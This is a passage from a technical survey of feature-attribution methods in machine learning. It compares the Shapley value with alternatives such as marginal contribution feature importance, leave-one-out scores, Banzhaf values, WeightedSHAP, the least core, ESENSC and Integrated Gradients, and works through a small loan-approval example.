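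For the scientist, v(S) is usually the performance of the best model that uses only the features in S, as in feature selection. The symmetry and dummy axioms still make sense for this game. Dummy is less contentious here, because a copy of a useful feature carries information about the outcome even if a model doesn't use it.

Efficiency is harder to defend. Suppose a lab measures one protein twice, and this protein alone predicts a disease. Symmetry and efficiency give each measurement half the total, although either one reveals as much as both together. A score for what a feature can reveal should give each measurement the full total. The usual argument for linearity is also weaker here, since the lab isn't explaining a sum of models.

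### The largest marginal contribution

The conference version by Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), also called *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, replaces Shapley's axioms with three others, for games in which adding a feature never lowers v:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least what it adds to all the other features together.
- Elimination: removing other features from the game never raises a feature's score.
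- Minimalism: no rule that satisfies the first two axioms gives any feature a lower score.

Only one rule satisfies all three. Marginal contribution feature importance, or MCI, is the most that a feature adds to any coalition:

MCI(i) = the maximum, over all coalitions S without i, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The proof starts with the coalition to which feature i adds the most and removes every feature outside that coalition except i. In this smaller game, the first axiom requires i's score to be at least that largest contribution. Under the elimination axiom, i's score in the full game cannot be lower. The largest contribution satisfies both axioms, so it is the smallest score allowed, which is the one the minimalism axiom requires.

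The elimination axiom reflects the idea that adding a feature can reveal that another is useful but cannot make it less useful. The Shapley value violates this axiom because a feature's score can fall when a copy of it is added. MCI satisfies symmetry and dummy, but it replaces efficiency and linearity with inequalities. The scores of a coalition's members add up to at least the coalition's value, and a feature's score in a sum of two games is at most the sum of its scores in each. Under MCI, copying a feature doesn't change any other feature's score, and the copy gets the same score as the original.

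Catav and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function from the beetle example. Suppose the temperature is right for half of all beetles, each mutation occurs in half, and the three factors are independent. If v measures information about wing length in bits, the Shapley value gives the temperature 0.65 and each mutation 0.15. If the temperature appears four times in the data, each copy gets 0.15 and each mutation 0.18, so the mutations now rank first. MCI gives the temperature 0.75 and each mutation 0.25, with or without the copies.

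Their simulations show the same effect. In one, the outcome was 3A + 2B + C, and the features were twelve noisy copies of A, four of B and one of C. MCI's rank correlation with the intended order was 0.68, about the highest possible with so many ties. The Shapley value and SAGE both scored −0.68, a complete reversal. But the intended order is right only if each copy of A is no less important for having eleven others, which is the point in dispute.

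Data on 571 breast cancer patients provide a more independent test, because biologists already know some of the relevant genes. The researchers mixed ten such genes with 40 random ones and measured how high each method ranked the ten, with 1 for a perfect ranking:

| Method | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Each gene alone | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
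| SAGE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Loss when one gene is removed | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

MCI did well, but scoring each gene alone was almost as good, so the results are weak evidence for taking a maximum over coalitions. The evidence that MCI's rankings are stable is stronger. When the researchers repeatedly replaced the 40 random genes, the average distance between rankings of the ten known genes was 0.03 for MCI and 0.23 for the Shapley value, where 0 means the same order.

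They also studied 7,889 hospital patients with bloodstream infections. Adding five measurements related to the red blood cell count multiplied the count's MCI score by 1.32 and roughly halved its Shapley score.

A maximum has its own weaknesses. If the estimates of v contain random errors, the maximum tends to pick a coalition where the error favours the feature. It can also give credit to a feature with no causal connection to the outcome. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives an example in which smoking causes cancer and leads people to chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. The data include gum chewing and earache but not smoking. Earache alone does not help predict cancer, but a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker than one with an earache. Earache therefore improves a prediction that already uses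 gum, and MCI gives it a positive score.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects the marginal contribution axiom because of this example and replaces it with an axiom that gives earache a score of 0. The choice between the two axioms depends on whether the scientist wants to know what helps predict cancer or what is causally connected to it.

### Leaving one feature out

The last row of the table shows leave-one-out importance, v(all) − v(all except i). Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend a version of it over the Shapley value. It has a clear meaning, the rise in prediction error when a model lacks the feature, and they see no comparable meaning in a Shapley value of 7.2. When v is based on prediction error, the Shapley value averages leave-one-out scores over models of every size. Like Fryer and colleagues, they object to counting so many poor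 models.

Correlation lowers leave-one-out scores. In a linear model, a feature's score is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. A feature with a coefficient of 5 and a variance of 1 scores 25 if it is independent of the other features, 25 × (1 − 0.9²) = 4.75 if it has a correlation of 0.9 with one of them, and 0 if one of them is an exact copy.

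Some researchers have suggested that the Shapley value overcomes this problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree, and use extreme cases to explain why. Here is their example with ten features, each with a variance of 1:

| Outcome, apart from noise | Features | Leave-one-out score of x₁ | Shapley value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x₁ | Independent | 81 | 81 |
| 9x₁ | Identical | 0 | 8.1 |
| x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
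| x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀ | Identical | 0 | 8.1 |

The paper's printed formula for the last Shapley value would give 100, which is more than the total of 81 to be divided among all ten features, but its own definition gives 8.1.

Verdinelli and Wasserman call the scores for identical features misleading, because x₁ alone determines the outcome in the second row and has no role in the fourth. But when all ten columns are identical, 9x₁ always equals x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀, so the two datasets are the same and no score computed from them could treat x₁ differently. They partly accept this, since they think one should conclude under perfect correlation that the importance of x₁ cannot be estimated.

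One proposed alternative to the Shapley axioms is a set of three axioms. A feature scores 0 if and only if the best prediction does not depend on it, its correlation with other features does not affect its score, and in a linear model its score is the square of its coefficient. One index that satisfies all three is based on the leave-one-out score the feature would have if it were independent of the others. Estimating this index requires predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur, where models are unreliable.

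Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore compromise by dividing the ordinary leave-one-out score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. This restores the score of 25 in the linear example. Correlation can still distort the score in other models, and for a feature that exactly copies another, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

### Four indices on two games

The taxicab and secret-holder games from Fryer and colleagues show how far the indices can disagree. All four indices below satisfy symmetry and dummy:

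| Index | Taxicab game | Secret-holder game | Efficiency | Linearity | Unaffected by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 3, 7, 10 | 0, 7, 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Shapley value | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| MCI | 3, 7, 10 | 3, 10, 10 | No | No | Yes |

In the taxicab game, a developer would prefer the leave-one-out scores, which single out feature 3. A scientist would prefer the MCI scores, because features 1 and 2 are also informative about the outcome.

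In the secret-holder game, leave-one-out gives 0 to both substitutes, features 2 and 3. MCI reflects the 10 that each can add to the right set of features, and it also gives credit to the secret holder, which scores 0 alone. But like the Shapley value, MCI ranks both substitutes above the secret holder, so it would mislead a developer who kept only the top two features.

No index can serve both developers and scientists, because they want exact copies of a feature treated differently. Catav and colleagues themselves advise against using MCI for feature selection.

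### Separating interaction from dependence

All these indices are calculated from v, which can be the same for two datasets even when the features work together differently. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two datasets with two normally distributed features. In the first, the features are independent and the outcome is x₁ + x₂. In the second, they have a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome also includes √6 times their product. In both datasets, each feature alone explains half of the outcome's variance and the two together explain all of it. Since v is identical, any index based on it gives the same scores for both datasets, whatever axioms the index satisfies.

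To tell the datasets apart, König and colleagues fit the best model that adds a function of one feature to a function of the other. The variance this model leaves unexplained comes from interaction. In the second dataset, interaction raises the share of variance that the features explain together by 26 percentage points, and dependence between the features lowers it by the same amount.

This method splits a leave-one-out score into what the feature explains alone, a gain from interaction, and a gain or loss from dependence. In data on about 6,500 wines, citric acid is one of the best single predictors of quality, but its leave-one-out score is close to 0 because it shares most of its information with volatile acidity. Residual sugar has a high score but predicts little alone. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which cancel out unless the model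 includes both. Dependence can therefore make two features more useful together, even without interaction.

In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) consider leave-one-out scores suitable for feature selection, but want another measure for describing which features carry a signal. To handle dependence, their method converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features according to how strongly each original feature varies with the independent ones. In their example with two identical columns, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, while the new method credits each with the full signal.

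That result depends on the conversion. For linear models with normally distributed features, their method reproduces Genizi's 1993 decomposition, whose scores add up to R². Genizi's formula gives two almost identical columns about half of the signal each, much as the Shapley value would. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a different conversion measures a different quantity, and warn against reading a high score as a sign that a model needs the feature.

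### When local and global scores conflict

People also expect scores for single cases to fit the scores for the whole dataset. Harel and colleagues would find it confusing if age were crucial to a loan model overall but irrelevant to every single borrower. They turn this expectation into two requirements:

- Value consistency: the global value of each coalition is the average of its values in single cases.
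- Importance consistency: each feature's global score is the average of its scores in single cases.

They prove that no rule can meet both requirements and also satisfy the three MCI axioms. For a dataset with one case, the local and global games are the same, so the same rule must apply to both. The two requirements then imply that a feature's score in an average of games is the average of its scores in those games. The MCI axioms conflict with this because they allow only the maximum, which is not linear.

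Their counterexample has two features and two equally likely cases. With some arithmetic slips corrected, it looks like this:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average game |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(first feature) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(second feature) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(both) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI scores | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

Averaged over the two cases, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 1.5, but in the average game they score 0.5 and 1. The first feature adds 1 when it comes after the second in case 1 and when it comes before the second in case 2, but in the average game it adds 0.5 in either position.

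The other three indices are linear, so they meet both requirements. Minimalism is the MCI axiom that causes the conflict. Without it, one could score a feature by summing its contributions to all coalitions. This rule is linear and satisfies the other two axioms, and in the example it gives 1 and 2 by either route. But its scores grow with the number of coalitions, so they are hard to interpret.

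The loan example also doesn't need such a strict requirement. The maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maximums, so a feature's global MCI score cannot exceed the average of its local scores. If age has a positive global score, it must have a positive local score for at least one borrower.

A second theorem by Harel and colleagues, on the Shapley value, requires a feature to have the same score in the data as in any model that predicts the data perfectly. Suppose the data record height in both centimetres and inches, and height determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only the centimetres and another only the inches. If a feature that a model doesn't use must score 0, each column scores 0 in one of the models, so both must score 0 in the data. This violates efficiency, because the two columns together determine the outcome.

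Harel and colleagues treat SHAP as giving zero to features the model ignores, but conditional SHAP can give such features nonzero scores, as the copied coin example showed. The requirement that links models to data is also doubtful, since an accurate explanation of one perfect model may not describe the data accurately.

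## Alternative axiom sets for explaining a single prediction

Researchers have also proposed alternatives to Shapley's axioms for explaining single predictions. Interaction indices change which scores an explanation contains, and logic-based scores use a different game. The rules below still give one score per feature, and most of them use the same games as SHAP. Since only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, any other rule for those games must violate at least one.

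A small example helps to compare them. A lender approves applicants who have an identity document and at least one of three proofs of income. The applicant has all four documents and the reference case has none. With the identity document as feature 1 and the proofs as features 2 to 4, v(S) is 1 if S contains feature 1 and at least one other feature, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 contributes 1 unless it joins first, so its Shapley value is 3/4. A proof contributes 1 only if feature 1 joins first and the proof joins second, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each proof gets 1/12.

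### Giving up efficiency

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out which rules remain without the efficiency axiom. They considered efficiency natural for fair division but wanted scores that describe the prospect of playing a particular role in a game. They kept linearity and symmetry and added two weaker conditions. The first is that no score may be negative if no player ever lowers the value of a coalition. The second is that if each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition they join, each player's score is the amount they add.

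The rules that meet these conditions are the semivalues. They average marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition, so they also satisfy dummy. Dubey and colleagues proved that each semivalue corresponds to exactly one probability distribution for a number t between 0 and 1. To compute feature i's score, draw t from this distribution, let each other feature be known with probability t, and record how much feature i adds. The score is the average over many such draws. The weight of each coalition of size s is therefore:

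p(s) = the average of t^s × (1 − t)^(n − s − 1) over the distribution of t

In the lender's game, feature 1 adds 1 − (1 − t)³ on average, which is the chance that at least one proof is known. A proof adds t(1 − t)², the chance that feature 1 is known and the other two proofs are not. Different choices of t give these scores:

| Value of t | Rule | Feature 1 | Each proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
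| Always 0 | Feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | Banzhaf value | 7/8 | 1/8 | 5/4 |
| Always 0.9 | A weighted Banzhaf value | 0.999 | 0.009 | 1.026 |
| Always 1 | Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All values equally likely | Shapley value | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency in every game. Rescaling the Banzhaf scores to add up to 1 would give 0.7 and 0.1 here, but the scaling factor differs from game to game, so the rescaled rule violates linearity.

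The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency but has a simple interpretation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, describe it as approximating v by a constant plus one number per feature. The Banzhaf scores minimise the sum of squared errors when all coalitions count equally. In the lender's game this sum is 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the Shapley scores with v(none) as the constant. However, the Banzhaf approximation is less accurate than the Shapley one for no documents, where it gives −0.19, and for all four, where it gives 1.06.

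The Banzhaf value also has attractive computational properties for models built from decision trees, according to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

### Learning the weights from a test

Without the efficiency axiom, the weights must be chosen some other way. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) choose them by how well the resulting scores perform on a test. They argue that efficiency is inessential because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order. Rescaling does preserve the order, but semivalues differ by more than a constant factor, so this is no reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

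Their test ranks the features by absolute score and reveals them one at a time, starting with the highest. After each step, it measures the gap between the model's prediction and its expected output given the revealed features. The sum of these gaps is the AUP, short for "area under the prediction recovery error curve", and a lower AUP is better. WeightedSHAP tries 13 sets of weights, including those of the Shapley value, and keeps the one with the lowest AUP, so it can never do worse than the Shapley value on this measure.

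Kwon and Zou show that the Shapley value can rank two features in the wrong order by this standard. In one example, the model is 1.5x₁ + x₂, and the features each have mean 0 and a correlation of 0.6. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the output is −0.5. The expected output is 2.1 when only x₁ is known and −3.8 when only x₂ is known. The Shapley values are 2.7 for x₁ and −3.2 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first by magnitude. However, the expected output is closer to the actual output when only x₁ is known, with a gap of 2.6 compared with 3.3 for x₂.

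This is weak evidence against the Shapley ranking, because the expected output with neither feature known is 0, which leaves a gap of only 0.5. Each feature is misleading on its own, and AUP ranks the less misleading one higher. The same is true of every input to this model for which AUP and the Shapley value rank the features differently.

A simulation with 100 features, all correlated at 0.6, gave a larger difference. The average AUP was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 1.65 for the Shapley value. The Shapley value had the lowest estimation error, at 6.16, compared with 7.90 for WeightedSHAP and 9.23 for leave-one-out. On four regression and four classification datasets, WeightedSHAP also recovered predictions better than the Shapley value and MCI, the maximum-based index from the discussion of global importance.

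WeightedSHAP selects its weights by AUP, so a lower AUP is not evidence that its explanations are better. Kwon and Zou partly address this with a second measure, which compares predictions from the revealed features with the true outcomes. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features scored 0.995, where 1 means perfect separation of the two classes, and the Shapley value always scored lower. But this measure also depends on revealing features in ranked order. If the model is accurate, features that recover its predictions quickly will usually recover the true outcomes quickly too, so the two measures are not independent.

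Kwon and Zou accept that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and let users supply their own. *FW-Shapley* (2025) later introduced a fast way to estimate such scores.

Because it learns the weights, WeightedSHAP violates linearity as well as efficiency. Each fixed set of weights gives a linear rule, but WeightedSHAP may choose different weights for two games and for their sum.

### Giving up linearity

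Li and colleagues deliberately drop linearity. They judge a ranking by adding features from the highest score to the lowest and summing v after each step, so a good ranking raises the output quickly. They construct two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, with sums of 10 and 9. When the two games are added together, the Shapley ranking gives −30, the worst possible sum, while the best ranking gives 0.

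They found this example by random search and report that there are many others. But the example's values jump up and down as players join, so it gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs in trained models.

Dropping efficiency alone does not solve this problem, because semivalues are also linear. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) makes a similar criticism of all probabilistic values, which average marginal contributions with fixed weights that may differ between players. Semivalues are the special case in which the weights depend only on coalition size (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*).

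One nonlinear alternative is the least core, which *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) also uses for attribution. A coalition S has a shortfall if its members' scores add up to less than v(S) − v(none). The least core contains the sets of scores that add up to the full total and make the largest shortfall as small as possible. If there are several, the egalitarian least core takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Li and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies the efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms.

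In the lender's game, it gives 1 to feature 1, the identity document, and 0 to each proof of income. The identity document and any one proof are together worth 1, so their scores must add up to at least 1 to avoid a shortfall. Since this holds for every proof and all the scores total only 1, nothing is left for the proofs. The result makes sense for three suppliers competing to sell the same part, because the buyer can threaten to go elsewhere, but no such bargaining takes place with proofs of income.

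Li and colleagues also propose rules that give up both linearity and efficiency. Like the Banzhaf value, these rules approximate v with one number per feature, but they raise the errors to a power other than 2. A higher power gives more weight to the largest errors. In the extreme case, which minimises only the largest error, feature 1 gets 3/4 and each proof gets 1/4.

They compared the rules on 12 datasets, using their own measure of how quickly a ranking raises the output. Their new rules came first on eight datasets, the egalitarian least core on two, and the best of ten size-weighted semivalues, including the Shapley value, on the other two. Some margins were tiny, such as on a credit dataset where the winning rule scored 3.38 and the Banzhaf value 3.37. The comparison shares WeightedSHAP's limitation of testing only the order of the scores.

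### Limiting the number of coalitions

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, start from the cost of computing Shapley values. Their rule needs only the values of coalitions of size 0, 1, n − 1 and n. It first averages what a feature adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to all the others:

b(i) = ½ [ v(i) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(all) − v(all except i) ]

A feature that adds nothing in either place is "inactive" and gets 0. The other features are active, and they share equally whatever is needed to reach the correct total. If m features are active, each of them gets:

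score(i) = b(i) + [ v(all) − v(none) − the sum of all b ] / m

For four or more features, Hiraki and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- Efficiency, as in Shapley's list.
- Null player, which is another name for dummy.
- Restricted differential marginality: if the differences between two active features' contributions are the same in two games with the same active features, the difference between their scores is the same too.
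- Pairwise interaction splitting: in a game without interactions among three or more features, each feature gets its own dividend and half of each pair's dividend.
- Information parsimony: the scores depend on the values of at most 2n + 2 coalitions.

The Shapley value satisfies the first four axioms. The fifth limits computation and does not describe what makes an explanation good. Hiraki and colleagues chose 2n + 2 by starting with the eight coalitions of a three-player game and allowing two more for each extra player. They also prove that the other four axioms require at least this many coalitions.

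In the lender's game, feature 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to the three proofs, so b(1) is 1/2. Each proof adds nothing to the empty coalition or to the other three features, so it is inactive. Feature 1 is the only active feature, so it also gets the remaining 1/2. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Hiraki and colleagues also describe an unadjusted version that shares the remainder among all features, active or not. It gives 5/8 to feature 1 and 1/8 to each proof, but violates the dummy axiom. If the lender's data included a fifth feature that does nothing, the unadjusted scores would be 0.6 for feature 1 and 0.1 for each of the others, including the useless one. The adjusted version gives 0 to the useless feature, but also to the proofs. Both versions score a proof the same as a useless feature in this game, because the two features differ only in coalitions that ESENSC doesn't use.

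The adjustment also makes the scores jump after tiny changes in the game. If proof 2 alone were worth 0.001 instead of 0, it would become active and its score would rise from 0 to about 0.25. ESENSC is undefined in games where no feature is active. This would happen if the lender accepted any two of four documents, since one document alone would never be enough and removing one from a complete file would make no difference. Hiraki and colleagues prove that no rule satisfies all five axioms once such games are included.

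With 30 features, ESENSC needs 62 coalition values, while exact Shapley values need more than a billion. Hiraki and colleagues tested it on models of Californian house prices with up to 512 features, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. They could compare it with exact SHAP scores only up to 16 features, eight of which were random noise added to enlarge the dataset. In their graphs, ESENSC stayed close to the exact scores and often matched them better than KernelSHAP and other common approximations did. On credit data with 6 to 16 features, they describe its rank correlation with exact SHAP as remarkably close to 1.

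Rules that divide the total in proportion to what each feature adds alone did much worse. If v(none) = 0, v(1) = 10, v(2) = −9 and v(1, 2) = 15, the separate effects add up to only 1, so the proportional rule multiplies each by 15 and gives 150 and −135. The Shapley scores are 17 and −2.

### Axioms for paths

Integrated Gradients comes from a separate tradition, whose axioms apply to the model f instead of the game v. Sarpong and Commey place the two traditions side by side. Both have efficiency and versions of linearity, dummy and symmetry. Two further axioms are more typical of path methods:

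- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Sensitivity: a feature that changes the prediction gets a nonzero score.

Exact Shapley values satisfy implementation invariance because v depends on a model's outputs and not on how the model computes them. Deep SHAP violates it in the earlier example of the product of three inputs.

Sensitivity can hold only in a narrow form, for cases that differ from the baseline in a single feature. Efficiency then gives that feature the whole difference in output, so the Shapley value with the same baseline satisfies this form too. Neither Integrated Gradients nor the Shapley value satisfies the broader form, since both give x₁ a score of 0 in the earlier cancellation example, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

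The two traditions differ most on symmetry. For the model f = x₁² × x₂, with the case (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output is 1 when both features have their actual values and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley value treats them as interchangeable and gives each 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, which the path version of symmetry allows because it applies only if swapping the two features never changes f.

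Integrated Gradients needs a smooth version of the lender's rule, such as x₁ × [1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄)], where 1 means the applicant has the document and 0 means it is missing. It then gives 3/4 to the first document and 1/12 to each of the other three, the same as the Shapley value. A fraction t of the way along the path, the rate of change is 1 − (1 − t)³ for the first document and t(1 − t)² for each of the others. These rates are the expected contributions from the semivalue calculation, and their values at t = 1/2 are the Banzhaf values.

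Replacing x₁ with x₁² leaves the output unchanged for every possible set of documents, but changes the Integrated Gradients scores to 9/10 for x₁ and 1/30 for each of the other three documents. For quantities such as income, the model's behaviour between the baseline and the case may be informative. But an applicant cannot have part of an identity document, so the change in scores here comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of smooth function.

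### Why the rankings often agree

These are the main results for the lender's game:

| Rule | What it gives up | Feature 1 | Each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | None of the four axioms | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf value | Efficiency | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Egalitarian least core | Linearity | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest largest error | Efficiency and linearity | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| ESENSC | Linearity | 1 | 0 |
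| ESENSC, unadjusted | Dummy | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| Integrated Gradients, with x₁² | Dependence on v alone | 9/10 | 1/30 |

Every rule in the table ranks feature 1 first and the proofs equally, although the scores differ widely. Zhu and colleagues note that Banzhaf and Shapley rankings are also often similar in practice, which might suggest that the choice of axioms hardly matters.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each feature its own dividend and half of each dividend it shares with one other feature. Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC does the same when no interaction involves more than two features. The three rules' scores can therefore differ only when three or more features interact. For instance, the Shapley value gives each feature a third of a dividend shared by three features, while the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter.

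Strong interactions of this size can reverse a ranking. The model 0.3x₁ + x₂x₃x₄, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, gives these scores:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂, x₃ and x₄, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| ESENSC | 0.175 | 0.375 |

The Banzhaf value ranks x₁ first, while the other two rules rank it last. ESENSC gives x₁ only 0.175, although x₁ adds exactly 0.3 to every coalition it joins.

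Similar rankings therefore suggest that a model has few strong interactions among three or more features. They aren't evidence for the axioms, since the rules agree partly because they share the same assumption. All three rules give each feature one half in both the AND and the OR model, so switching between them doesn't address an objection to that result.

Rankings agree much less when methods differ in more than their weights. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices like the value function and the baseline. For someone who only needs a ranking, those choices may well matter more than the choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

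### Choosing without circularity

Some of the evidence for these rules is circular. WeightedSHAP does well on the measure used to choose its weights. ESENSC's scores are close to exact SHAP scores, which makes it a good approximation of SHAP but not necessarily a good alternative for someone who doubts SHAP scores.

A measure may also give the same score to rankings that differ in ways that matter. In the lender's game, a ranking has an AUP of 1 whether it puts the identity document first or puts a proof first and the identity document second. In both cases, the first document alone leaves the expected output at 0 and the second raises it to 1. Yet the lender can do without any one proof but not without the identity document.

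One way to avoid circularity is to start from a question whose answer doesn't depend on any attribution method. Suppose the lender's system has a 10% chance of losing each document, and the lender wants to know how much receiving a particular document raises the chance of approval. The answer is the semivalue with t fixed at 0.9, which is 0.999 for the identity document and 0.009 for each proof. The weights come from a fact about the lender's system, so the lender doesn't need to find any axiom appealing. But the answer applies only to that question, and many people who ask for an explanation don't have such a specific question in mind.

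One could compare the rules on a task that played no part in choosing the weights, such as having users predict how the model will respond when a feature changes. In a study with real users, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight ways of filling in unknown features, but always with Shapley scores. The same design could compare Shapley, Banzhaf and ESENSC scores. The models would need strong interactions among three or more features, since otherwise participants would see nearly the same numbers under all three rules.
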